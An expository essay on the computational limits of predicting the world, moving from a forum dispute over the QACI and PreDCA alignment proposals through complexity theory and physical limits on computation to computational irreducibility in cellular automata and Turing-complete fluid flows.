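# Predicting the real world without simulating it: computational limits on causal inference and planning

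## The question and the complexity theory it needs

Laplace's demon is an imagined intellect that knows the laws of motion and the position and momentum of every atom in the universe at one moment, and computes the entire future and past from them. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described it in 1814, near the start of an essay on probability. He thought that the world is deterministic, and that people need probabilities because their knowledge and reasoning fall far short of the demon's.

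Anyone who chooses between actions faces a small version of the demon's problem. A town council considering a flood barrier wants to know what would happen with the barrier and what would happen without it. This is a causal query, a question about what would happen, or how probable an outcome would be, if someone took a given action. A full simulation would answer it by computing every later state of the river and the town, in full detail, from their initial state and the laws of physics. A computer that did this for the whole universe would have to be part of the universe it was computing. Nobody answers questions about rivers this way, yet engineers can often say roughly what a barrier will do before it is built. Computer scientists, statisticians and physicists have studied which questions about consequences can be answered with little computation, what methods answer them, and where those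 methods fail.

### A dispute about simulating the universe

The gap came up in an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI alignment post. Alignment is the problem of giving AI systems goals that people would endorse. A critic objected to QACI and PreDCA, two proposals that identify things in the world, such as a particular person, by locating them in a computation of the universe from its beginning.

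QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) is an attempt to define an AI's goal through one person's answers. The person receives a file, thinks about it for a day and sends back a reply. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have replied to a different file. *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* (Leake and Persson, June 2023) gives a mathematical version. It starts from possible initial states of the universe, finds the file as a string of bits in some later state, replaces it with another string of the same length, and looks for the answer in the future of the altered world.

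The researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), which tries to define who an AI's user is and what that user wants. The AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing, picks out the human user among them, and uses that person's behaviour to infer their utility function, a numerical scale of how good outcomes are. It then serves that utility function. PreDCA builds on a theory from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which includes a rule for working out which computations the physical universe executes.

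The critic objected that this is infeasible for any intelligence, whether its brain runs on 100 watts or 100 gigawatts. The demon does not fit inside the universe that it simulates, and chaos (the rapid growth of tiny errors) means that anything less than the exact state cannot give an exact match. The critic recommended formalisms that start from a patch of spacetime with conditions at its edges.

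Tamsin Leake, who posts as Carado and co-founded the alignment research group Orthogonal, gave two replies. First, there may be enough computing power after all. The region of spacetime that could have influenced us is supposedly much smaller than the region we can still influence, so a large enough quantum computer, built in the future, might simulate the past. Leake granted that finding the right initial state could take exponential time. Second, the simulation is unnecessary. Leake could not say what a neighbour was thinking at noon yesterday, but could say that the thoughts were more likely to be about French things than Korean things, and about the neighbour's own family than Leake's. A superintelligent AI could similarly assign probabilities to guesses about what its goal amounts to, keep refining them, and choose the action with the best expected result across the guesses.

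The critic accepted the second reply, agreeing that the proposals do not fail in the way the objection had supposed, but still disputed the first. The critic argued that no computer will ever know, to five decimal places, the air temperature at a chosen spot above the ocean at the moment the apple touched Newton's head. Leake answered that the past is one computation, however chaotic, and that a machine with enough room could run it, though quantum mechanics might make this impossible. The critic doubted that there would ever be enough room, but thought that coarser facts about the past, down to the people who influenced history, might be recoverable. The critic also remained sceptical that the definitions would converge on the right universe as an AI learned more.

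Leake's second reply seems right as far as it goes. A definition can fix a quantity without giving anyone a way to compute it. For example, the number of grains of sand on Earth at noon on 1 January 1900 is definite, and a geologist can put bounds on it without counting. *QACI* needs no more than that, since the AI in Leake and Persson's version only makes guesses about the score that the mathematics defines. The April 2024 post *The formal goal is a pointer* defends the whole approach in the same way, arguing that a formal goal only has to point at human values, and the AI can find out by cleverer means what it points at.

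But this moves the difficulty to making good guesses. Leake guesses well about the neighbour because Leake has easily obtained knowledge that stands in for a brain scan, such as where the neighbour lives. Without such knowledge, Leake would still have a probability distribution, but it would be useless. One reader of *The formal goal is a pointer* asked how to keep an AI from making a catastrophic mistake while it is confident enough to act but not yet clever enough to understand its goal. Another remarked that an AI able to guess correctly about simulated universes could also guess correctly about nanotechnology designs. Guessing well about a computation that takes too much compute to run is therefore a strong ability in itself, and whether anything could have it depends on the computation.

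### Three demands on a prediction

The two sides were also asking for different things. One asked for the temperature above the ocean to five decimal places, which is part of the exact state of the world. The other asked what the neighbour was probably thinking, which only requires a probability for one event. An AI choosing between two actions needs even less, because it only has to know which is better.

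These can differ greatly in how much computation they require. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of action a, which is the sum over all outcomes s of P(s if a) × U(s), where P(s if a) is the probability of s if the agent takes action a and U(s) is how good s is. To rank actions a and b, an agent needs only the sign of EU(a) − EU(b). If its estimate of each expected utility is off by at most ε, it ranks the actions correctly whenever their true expected utilities differ by more than 2ε. If they differ by less, the agent may choose the worse action, but it loses at most 2ε in expected utility.

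Suppose the council's barrier costs 4 million pounds and a flood would do 50 million pounds of damage. If only money counts, the barrier is worth building when it lowers the chance of a flood over its lifetime by more than 8 percentage points. This reduction is the chance of a flood without the barrier minus the chance with it, so anything the barrier does not affect cancels out. Even an engineer's rough estimate that the reduction is between 15 and 40 points is enough to justify building it.

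Ranking actions can be about as hard as computing probabilities, though. If an agent correctly ranks a bet that pays 1 if the river floods and nothing otherwise against a sure payment of 0.5, its choice reveals whether the probability of a flood is above one half. Repeating the choice with a sure payment of 0.75 if the probability is above one half, or 0.25 if it is below, halves the remaining range. Twenty such rankings determine the probability to within one part in a million. So a method that ranked every pair of actions correctly could also compute every probability with little extra work. The saving comes from decisions whose options are far apart in expected value, not from ranking itself.

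The sections that follow test each of these demands: the exact state, the probability and the ranking.

### Reasoners with no budget

Two mathematical ideals describe how prediction and choice would work with unlimited computation. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, covers prediction. Its hypotheses are computer programs, each of which generates a stream of observations. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The reasoner discards every program whose output conflicts with what it has seen, and predicts the next observation by a weighted vote among the rest. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions. Its programs take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing actions the same way.

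No computer can carry out either of them. The reasoner would have to know which programs will ever produce the right output, and no general procedure can determine that. A program may run for a million years before it prints the right string, and if the program is short, it carries much of the weight.

Causal queries have a second problem, which would remain even if somebody supplied the right program. The program covers the agent's whole stream of observations. It need not contain a separate, faster way to compute a single fact, such as whether the river floods in March, and the definition provides no method except running the program until its output reaches March. One such program might compute an entire universe and then output what one camera in it records. QACI belongs to the same family, since Leake and Persson favour simple programs for finding strings of bits in states of the universe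 (and penalise slow ones). The critic's picture of a simulation from the beginning comes from this approach.

### Combinatorial explosion

A model of something much smaller than the universe can also have too many states to check one by one. Suppose the council's engineers describe the river with 100 yes-or-no variables, such as whether the ground is frozen or whether a given sluice is open. These have 2^100 joint states, about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that checked a billion billion states a second would need about 40,000 years to go through them. Ten more variables would raise that to 41 million years, so a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more variables in the same time. The number of possible plans grows in the same way, and ten options at each of 30 steps make 10^30 plans.

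This exponential growth in the number of cases as variables or steps are added is called the combinatorial explosion. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) compares its scale to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He writes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before a computer finished searching through 2^1000 candidate proofs.

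A problem can have a huge number of cases and still take little work to solve. A hundred coin tosses also have 1.3 × 10^30 possible outcomes, but we can calculate the chance of at least 60 heads without listing them. A table with about 5,000 entries, which records the chance of each number of heads after each toss, gives the exact answer, roughly 2.8%. This works because the tosses are independent and only the total number of heads matters. Complexity theory tries to find out whether a problem has structure of this sort to exploit, and how much.

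### The complexity classes

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of instances. "Multiply two numbers" is a problem, and 17 × 23 is an instance of it. The theory measures how the number of computing steps grows with n, the size of the instance. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in n, such as n or n², and inefficient if the time grows exponentially, like 2^n. Aaronson contrasts multiplication with factoring. The method children learn at school multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. The reverse task, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors, takes about 2^n steps by trying every divisor. The fastest known method takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, which is far fewer but still grows faster than any polynomial in n.

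Aaronson admits that the dividing line between polynomial and exponential time is crude, since an algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps would be faster than one that takes n^10000 at any input size that arises in practice. He defends the line from experience, because polynomial algorithms have often turned out to be usable and exponential ones unusable.

P is the class of problems that some polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class of problems for which such an algorithm can check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard, as with a Sudoku puzzle. If P and NP were the same class, any solution that is easy to check would also be easy to find. Kurt Gödel raised the underlying question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, asking how fast a machine could find a proof of n symbols if one exists. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but essentially all complexity theorists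 assume that they do.

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether any setting of the yes-or-no variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Deciding whether we can set the sluices so that every district stays dry is a problem of this form if the model of the river is simple enough to write as a formula.

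Computing probabilities leads to counting problems, which belong to the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"). If each of the 100 variables is a fair coin toss, the probability that the town floods is the number of joint states with a flood, divided by 2^100. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, and it can be much harder. Suppose the town floods if the first and second sluices both fail, or the third and seventh, or any of a long list of such combinations. Finding one way to flood the town is trivial, but counting all the ways exactly is as hard as any problem in #P. Richard Karp and Michael Luby showed in the 1980s that careful random sampling can efficiently estimate the count for lists like this to within 1%, or any other chosen percentage. Accepting a small error can therefore make a hard counting problem tractable, though not in every case.

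PSPACE is larger again, or so everyone believes. It contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NP and the counting problems both fit inside these limits, because a machine can go through all the cases one by one, reuse the same memory for each and keep a tally. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Many of them concern long sequences of moves, or moves against an opponent, where a solution may be too long to write down, let alone check. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs gives an idea of the lengths involved. A complete description of the board fits on a postcard, and the shortest solution has about 1.8 × 10^19 moves. (The puzzle itself is easy, since a short rule generates all the moves. A planning problem in general comes with no such rule.)

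### What a hardness proof asserts

A proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm gives the right answer on every instance. This is a worst-case result. It cannot show that a particular instance is hard, because a trivial program can print the answer to any single instance. It also does not show that most instances are hard, that the instances found in practice are hard, or that approximate answers are hard to compute. For example, satisfiability is the textbook NP-hard problem, but engineers who verify chip designs routinely solve instances with hundreds of thousands of variables, because solvers exploit the structure of those formulas. An exponential algorithm may also be fast enough when instances are small, such as those with 30 variables.

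Hardness can still matter in practice. Factoring is not known to be NP-hard, yet nobody has a fast way to factor the product of two large random primes on an ordinary computer. Much of the cryptography on the Internet relies on typical instances being hard in this way. An opponent who chooses the instances can also look for hard ones. A worst-case proof does not settle whether the causal queries an agent actually meets are more like chip designs or more like products of large primes.

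## What a full simulation of the universe would cost

The most ambitious way to answer a causal query is to simulate the whole universe and observe the result. Physics limits how much any computer can do with a given amount of energy, time and matter, so we can estimate how much computation the universe could have performed so far and compare it with what a simulation would need. Lloyd (2002), in *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, estimated that the universe could have performed about 10^120 elementary operations on about 10^90 bits.

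### Energy, time and entropy

A computer's energy limits how fast it can compute. To perform an operation, it must change something physical, such as the spin of an atomic nucleus, into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the old one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds for such a change, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. A computer that used all the mass-energy of a kilogram of matter could therefore make at most about 5 × 10^50 changes a second. Splitting the energy among many processors does not raise this total, because each processor then runs proportionally slower.

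Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter whose light has had time to reach us. In 10^10 years light travels about 10^26 metres, which gives a volume of roughly 10^78 cubic metres. At an average density of 10^−27 kilograms per cubic metre, it contains about 10^51 kilograms of matter, equivalent to 10^68 joules of energy. Dividing by ħ (Lloyd ignores small factors such as π/2) gives 10^102 operations a second. The universe has existed for about 3 × 10^17 seconds, so the maximum total is close to 10^120 operations.

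Entropy limits memory. The number of bits a system can hold is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states it can have, given its energy and volume. Matter would have the most available states if it all turned into radiation. At the density above, this radiation would have a temperature of about 19 degrees above absolute zero and could hold about 7 × 10^11 bits per cubic metre, or close to 10^90 bits over the whole volume. Reaching that figure would require using every degree of freedom of every particle. Including gravity raises the memory to about 10^120 bits, but Lloyd warns in the longer preprint *Computational capacity of the universe* that a proper count must wait for a full quantum theory of gravity.

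By comparison, Lloyd's deliberately generous estimate was that all the world's computers in 2002 had 10^21 bits of memory and had performed 10^31 operations over the previous two years.

The two large numbers are upper limits on the computing that matter can have done since the Big Bang. Lloyd argues that they are also lower limits on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly, following every interaction. A program that took a shortcut might need fewer operations, if a shortcut exists. Together, these limits mean that a computer made of all the matter in the universe could only just simulate the universe directly as fast as events happen, and no matter would be left over for the universe itself.

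### What a quantum computer saves

Lloyd's lower limit is for a quantum computer. An ordinary computer would need far more resources, because the description of a quantum system grows exponentially with the number of particles. The state of one electron is a wavefunction, which we can approximate by a list of numbers, one for each place where the electron might be. With K grid points along each of three dimensions, the list has K^3 entries. The positions of two electrons can depend on each other, so their joint wavefunction needs an entry for every pair of places, or K^6 entries. For N electrons, it needs K^(3N).

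One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. On a coarse grid of ten points per dimension, their wavefunction has 10^84 entries, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Two more electrons would bring the count to 10^90, which is Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in the universe. Electrons are identical, so many of the entries are repeats. Leaving spin aside, removing the repeats divides the salt count by about 3 × 10^29, which leaves roughly 10^54 entries, still far too many to store. Chemists therefore use approximations.

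A quantum computer avoids the long list because its parts follow the same rules as the electrons. Its basic unit of memory is the qubit, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing the joint state of n qubits takes 2^n numbers, but the computer holds the state without listing them. Since 2^280 is more than 10^84, 280 qubits are enough to hold the salt wavefunction.

The machine must then change this state as nature would. Lloyd showed in 1996 how to do this efficiently when interactions are local, meaning that each involves only a few particles. The 28 electrons form 378 pairs, and the electrons in each pair repel each other. Each electron also moves and is attracted to the nuclei. The machine divides time into short steps and applies these effects one after another within each step. For two effects A and B and a simulated time t, the method replaces e^(−i(A+B)t), which is hard to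 carry out directly, with n repetitions of e^(−iAt/n) e^(−iBt/n). Applying the effects in sequence introduces an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The number of operations grows only polynomially with the number of particles and the simulated time.

A quantum computer doesn't need exponentially large memory, but it still has to simulate the history step by step. It also needs the right starting state, and for some systems even the lowest-energy state is believed to take a quantum computer exponential time to find. Real qubits are also prone to errors, and correcting them takes many physical qubits for each reliable one.

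The result is also hard to read. Measuring the 280 qubits returns one arrangement of the electrons and destroys the rest of the state, so the 10^84 numbers can't be read out. Estimating the probability of an outcome to within about one percentage point would take a few thousand runs of the whole simulation. This may be enough for a causal query. The council in the flood barrier example only needs to know how often the river floods in runs with the barrier and in runs without it.

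### Devices that answer questions about themselves

Even a computer with unlimited speed and memory would be part of the world it was predicting. David Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) reviews a theory of what such a machine can reliably find out.

Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. Wolpert calls any agent or machine that answers yes-or-no questions an inference device, and describes it by two functions on U. X(u) is how the device is set up in history u, including the question it is asked, and Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be a physical variable, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?". That is, in every history with X(u) = x,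 the answer Y(u) is 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ. The definition covers observation, memory and control as well as prediction.

No device can infer everything, because no device can correctly answer the question "Is your answer no?". Here Γ, the quantity to be inferred, is the device's own answer, Y. A correct device would have to answer yes exactly when its answer is no, so Y would equal −Y, which is impossible because Y is either 1 or −1. The limit remains even if Laplace builds a second demon to handle the questions that defeat the first, and an overseer to choose between them, because the whole team is also a device that cannot infer its own answer.

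Wolpert's other main theorem is that, of two distinguishable devices, at most one can infer the other's answer. He calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose two such devices, Bob and Alice, could each infer the other's answer. Then some setup of Bob makes him correct on "Is Alice's answer yes?", so under it his answer always equals hers. Some setup of Alice makes her correct on "Is Bob's answer no?", so under it her answer is always the opposite of his. Since the devices are distinguishable, some possible history contains both setups, and in that history their answers would have to be both equal and opposite.

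These proofs use no physics. They hold even in a finite, deterministic universe without chaos, and for machines more powerful than any computer we know how to describe. Wolpert concludes that, on one reading, Laplace was wrong, because even a deterministic universe could not contain an intellect that reliably predicted that universe's whole future before it happened.

But the theorems rule out very little that the council would want to know. The question the device cannot answer correctly is about its own answer, and the proof does not rule out predicting the sky or the river. Even when a forecast changes what people do, a forecaster can often allow for that effect. Wolpert points out that engineers who design control systems do this routinely.

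The limit on pairs also applies only when correct inference must be guaranteed. Wolpert gives an example in which two distinguishable devices infer each other with accuracy as close to perfect as we like, because the clashing pair of questions hardly ever comes up. A weaker limit applies if the two setups are statistically independent. When each device has two equally likely setups, the product of their accuracies is at most 1/4, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Each could reach 1/2, for example. This limit might matter to two rivals trying to outguess each other, but it has little bearing on a flood forecast.

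### A universe that contains its own simulation

A computer that simulated the whole universe would have to simulate itself, including the simulation it was running, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation? (2022)* relies partly on this kind of recursion to conclude that nobody can simulate a universe from within, however powerful computers become. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves that under certain assumptions the recursion doesn't prevent such a simulation. He published a journal version as *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025).

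Wolpert assumes that time passes in discrete steps and that the universe follows a deterministic rule that a computer could calculate. Everything outside the simulating computer has a finite number of possible states. The computer can run any program, can add memory as needed, and begins by reading the exact state of everything outside it.

The proof uses a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. He showed that for any computable procedure that takes the text of a program as one of its inputs, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. Wolpert's procedure takes the initial state of the outside world and a program p, and computes the state of the whole universe at time T if the computer starts with p loaded. So some program carries out this procedure with itself as p. It eventually stops, and its output describes everything at time T, including the computer.

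The simulation always finishes after time T. If it had finished by then, the computer's memory at time T would contain a full description of the universe at that time, including both the outside world and the memory itself, so the memory would have to be longer than itself. The nesting also ends because of this delay, since at time T the simulated computer is still partway through its own simulation.

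One of Wolpert's examples shows that self-simulation can be simple, though he admits the example is a mild form of cheating. The computer reads in the state of the outside world, then only counts until time T. After that, it calculates what has happened outside. Its own state at T is easy to include because it consisted of just a stored copy of the initial data and a counter.

Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets his assumptions, and the one about memory looks especially doubtful. If the universe has a fixed, finite number of states, a computer inside it has fewer, so it cannot have a different memory state for each possible state of the universe. Any extra memory would have to be made from matter outside the computer. The computer also could not read in the exact state of everything, because quantum mechanics forbids making a perfect copy of an unknown state. The recursion argument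 fails logically, but limited memory could still make self-simulation impossible in our universe.

### Room in the future to compute the past

Leake suggested that a computer built in the future could simulate our past. The timing, at least, would work, since the machine would finish after the events it was computing. Leake compared the idea to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. An agent in that grid, he argued, could build an exact simulation of its own past if it had enough space. The Game of Life has an unlimited grid and no randomness, so it fits Wolpert's assumptions better than our universe does.

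Lloyd's estimate supports Leake less than it first appears to. He also writes the number of operations as (t/t_P)^2, where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds. By this formula, a universe ten times as old could have done a hundred times as much computing, so rerunning the first tenth of its history would use only 1% of the total. But the number grows as the square of the age because more galaxies come into view over time, and Lloyd derived the formula for a universe whose energy is mostly matter.

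Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, a probe that left today could never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light years away, even at almost the speed of light. The matter that has had time to influence us now extends to about 46 billion light years, a region with more than 20 times the volume. Although the future light cone may be far larger than the past one in space and time, it contains much less matter for us to build with. A machine made of all the matter we can reach might make up for its lower speed by running for hundreds of billions of years, but at today's density it would have less than a twentieth of the memory that all the matter in the larger region could provide. Starting from a simple initial state would not solve this memory shortage, because the machine would still have to hold the complicated later states.

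A full simulation would also need an initial state. If the laws of physics are reversible, the complete present state determines the past, but that state includes light that left Earth on the day Newton's apple fell, and no machine can catch up with that light to measure it. The alternative is to guess a simple initial state for the universe and run the simulation forward from there.

Leake's caveat about quantum mechanics is a serious one here. On the standard account, the initial state determines only the probability of each history, so a simulation would produce a random history and the machine would have to repeat it until ours came up. If just 400 quantum events with even odds separated our history from the alternatives, this would take about 2^400 runs on average, or 2.6 × 10^120, which is more than the number of single operations in Lloyd's estimate. The best quantum search methods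 would cut the number of runs to roughly its square root, but 800 events would bring it back to about 2^400, and a Geiger counter recording ordinary background radiation can click 800 times in an hour.

The critic therefore seems right that no machine will recover the exact past. This argument does not rule out recovering coarser facts, because that does not require the machine to identify one exact history.

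Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant made the size limit a starting point for their theory of agents. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), they contrast someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and could in principle know all of it, with an agent that lives inside its world and is made of the same stuff. The second agent is smaller than the world it models. AIXI is more like the video game player, since it is outside its environment and has enough computing power to consider every computable world in full. Even if the laws and initial state of our universe fit into a short program, an agent inside it would have no room to run that program, so it has to choose its actions using models that leave out most of the world.

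## Computations that cannot be shortened

An agent that can't simulate its world step by step could still predict it exactly if the calculation had a shortcut, as many do. For example, finding 3^64 by repeated multiplication takes 63 steps, but squaring 3 six times gives the same number and skips most of the powers in between. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most processes have no such shortcut. He called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states faster than by computing the steps in between. This limit would apply even to someone who knew the initial state perfectly.

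### Rule 90 and Rule 110

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, which John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam invented in the 1940s. The simplest kind is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. All the cells change at once at every step, and each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so a rule is a list of eight new values, one for each combination, and there are 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by reading its eight values as a binary number.

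| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre, Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New centre, Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes the exclusive-or (⊕) of its two neighbours, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. If each cell i starts with the value a_i, it holds a_(i−1) ⊕ a_(i+1) after one step and (a_(i−2) ⊕ a_i) ⊕ (a_i ⊕ a_(i+2)) after two. The two copies of a_i cancel, which leaves a_(i−2) ⊕ a_(i+2). Two steps therefore have the same effect as one step with neighbours twice as far away. The same reasoning applies each time the number of steps doubles, so after 2^k steps the row is the exclusive-or of two copies of the starting row, one shifted 2^k cells left and the other 2^k cells right.

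Any other number of steps is a sum of powers of two. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six passes over the row give the same result as 1,000 steps. In *Quasi-Linear Cellular Automata*, Moore (1997) calculated how long it takes to find a single cell after t steps of this kind of rule. Simulation fills in a triangle of about t²/2 cells. The shortcut takes time proportional to t, or to log t if many processors share the work. A single processor can't do better in general, because reading the starting cells already takes time proportional to t.

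Rule 110 looks no more complicated. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). But the terms no longer cancel, and the long-run behaviour is hard to foresee. For example, when the row starts with a single 1, one small structure first appears after 2,867 steps (Wolfram Science, a website for Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*).

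Cook had earlier proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. The row encodes a program and its data, with one repeating pattern on the left, another on the right and a block between them. In Cook's construction, a program that took t steps could need exponentially many steps of Rule 110. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, gave a construction that needs only polynomially many, and used it to show that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete.

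A P-complete problem is among the hardest in P to split up between processors. Simulating Rule 110 for t steps takes about t² operations, so predicting it is in P. Neary and Woods showed that every other problem in P can be turned into a question about a cell of Rule 110. Many processors working together can predict Rule 90 in time proportional to log t. If they could predict Rule 110 that fast, or even in time proportional to some power of log t, they could speed up every problem in P in the same way. Most complexity theorists think this is impossible, though nobody has proved it. The result doesn't rule out one processor predicting Rule 110 in, say, t^1.5 operations.

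Some rules that lack Rule 90's cancellation are still easier to predict than Rule 110. Moore's *Predicting Non-linear Cellular Automata Quickly by Decomposing Them into Linear Ones* extends his methods to some more complicated automata by breaking them into layers that each have a shortcut. Many processors working in parallel can then predict these automata in about (log t)² time. The lack of an obvious shortcut is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

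### Defining irreducibility

A computer can reach step n of any one-dimensional cellular automaton without computing every earlier step. In *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, Natal and Al-saadi (2025) precompute a table that advances a cell k steps at once. For k = 3, the new value depends on seven cells, so the table has 128 entries. The table quadruples in size with each extra step, so the best k grows only as log n, and the time to reach step n falls from about n² to n²/log n.

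The saving is real but small. Natal and Al-saadi tested the method on Rule 30, which is known for looking random. They estimate that a table covering 27 steps would take up 4.5 petabytes and need about 60 years to overtake an ordinary well-optimised simulation.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, look for a definition of computational irreducibility under which an algorithm doesn't count as a shortcut just because it takes a trivially different route. For example, an algorithm could pass through states that differ slightly from the automaton's and convert the last one into the right answer. Nobody would call this a shortcut, even though the algorithm never visits the automaton's own states.

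The definition concerns a function f that gives a whole number f(n) for each n, such as row n of an automaton written as a number. It uses Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. An enumerating machine for f writes down f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n). An approximation of this machine writes down other results r_1, r_2, …, r_n, and a fixed program P can convert each one into the corresponding value of f. Converting r_n must take at most a constant multiple of T(n)/n, where T(n) is the time that the most efficient machine needs, so a conversion takes about as long as an average step. The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes it does so by running some such approximation as far as r_n and then converting r_n into f(n).

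Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no machine can compute an irreducible function faster than the fastest enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. A function can be slow to compute without being irreducible. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) gives the example of n factorial, the product of the numbers from 1 to n. The natural methods all take about n multiplications, but they can multiply the numbers in any order, so they need not compute the factorials of smaller numbers along the way.

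Nobody has proved that Rule 110 meets this definition, or that any irreducible function exists at all, as Zwirn (2023) acknowledges in *Explaining Emergence*. Such a proof is hard because it would have to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Proving that P and NP differ is hard for the same reason. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) suggest in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* that Wolfram's principle be read as the claim that we know of no shortcut, rather than that none exists. This weaker claim seems to be the most that the evidence supports for any particular automaton.

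### The time hierarchy theorem

Some computations provably can't be shortened much, but the proof concerns programs in general. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye use, some problems can be solved in about n² (log n)² steps but not in n² steps.

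The proof constructs such a problem using a machine that takes the text of a program, runs the program on that text for at most a fixed number of steps, and gives the opposite answer if the program finishes. No program that always finishes within that limit can solve the same problem, because when given its own text it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. The machine needs slightly more time than the limit, because running another program involves some bookkeeping.

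No program can take an arbitrary program and its input and always predict the output much faster than the program itself would produce it. Zwirn and Delahaye put the greatest possible saving at a factor of about (log n)². This ignores constant factors, since a machine can always be made several times faster by having it handle several symbols at once. Unlike most results in complexity theory, this limit doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

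A weaker limit applies to Rule 110. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) reports that Rule 110 can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine in about t² log t steps of its own. If a problem needs about t steps on a Turing machine, Rule 110 can therefore solve it in about T = t² log t steps. A method that could always predict the result in far fewer than √T operations would solve the problem in fewer than t steps, which is impossible. So, ignoring logarithms, predicting T steps of Rule 110 takes at least √T operations in the worst case, even when the starting row has a short description.

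By this limit, predicting Rule 110 a trillion steps ahead takes at least about a million operations, and direct simulation takes about 10^24. Rule 90, started with a single 1, needs only a few dozen, because the time to compute a cell at step n is then proportional to log n, as Natal and Al-saadi note. Rule 110 is therefore provably harder to predict than Rule 90 started this way, but nobody knows how many operations it needs between a million and 10^24.

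### Quantum systems

Lloyd's method for quantum computers still goes through a system's history step by step. Dominic Berry, Graeme Ahokas, Richard Cleve and Barry Sanders showed in 2007 that any general method needs an amount of computation that grows at least in proportion to the simulated time, a result known as the no-fast-forwarding theorem.

The proof uses a particle that hops along a pair of rails. A hidden list of N bits sets the layout. The rails run straight where a bit is 0 and cross where it is 1. The particle starts on the upper rail, and the strengths of the hops ensure that it reaches the far end after a time proportional to N. It arrives on the upper rail if the number of 1s is even and on the lower rail if it is odd. Predicting which rail it arrives on therefore reveals whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Earlier work had shown that even a quantum computer must look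 up at least N/2 of the bits to find that out, and a simulation that took far fewer than N steps could not look up that many.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every system when given only a way to look up the system's interactions. But Yosi Atia and Dorit Aharonov showed in 2017 that a quantum computer can fast-forward certain systems exponentially, including some whose particles move without interacting.

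### Fluids that compute

Moore asked in the early 1990s whether the motion of a fluid could carry out any computation. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a frictionless flow that can. A particle's starting point encodes a Turing machine's data, and the particle later enters a certain region if and only if the machine halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a machine will halt, so none can decide in every case whether the particle will reach the region.

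In *Turing complete Navier–Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025), Søren Dyhr, Ángel González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas found examples that obey the equations for fluids with friction. Friction, which real fluids have, might have prevented the construction, so they chose flows on which the frictional force is zero. Later in 2025, Miranda and Isaac Ramos announced a similar result for a ball bouncing around a two-dimensional billiard table.

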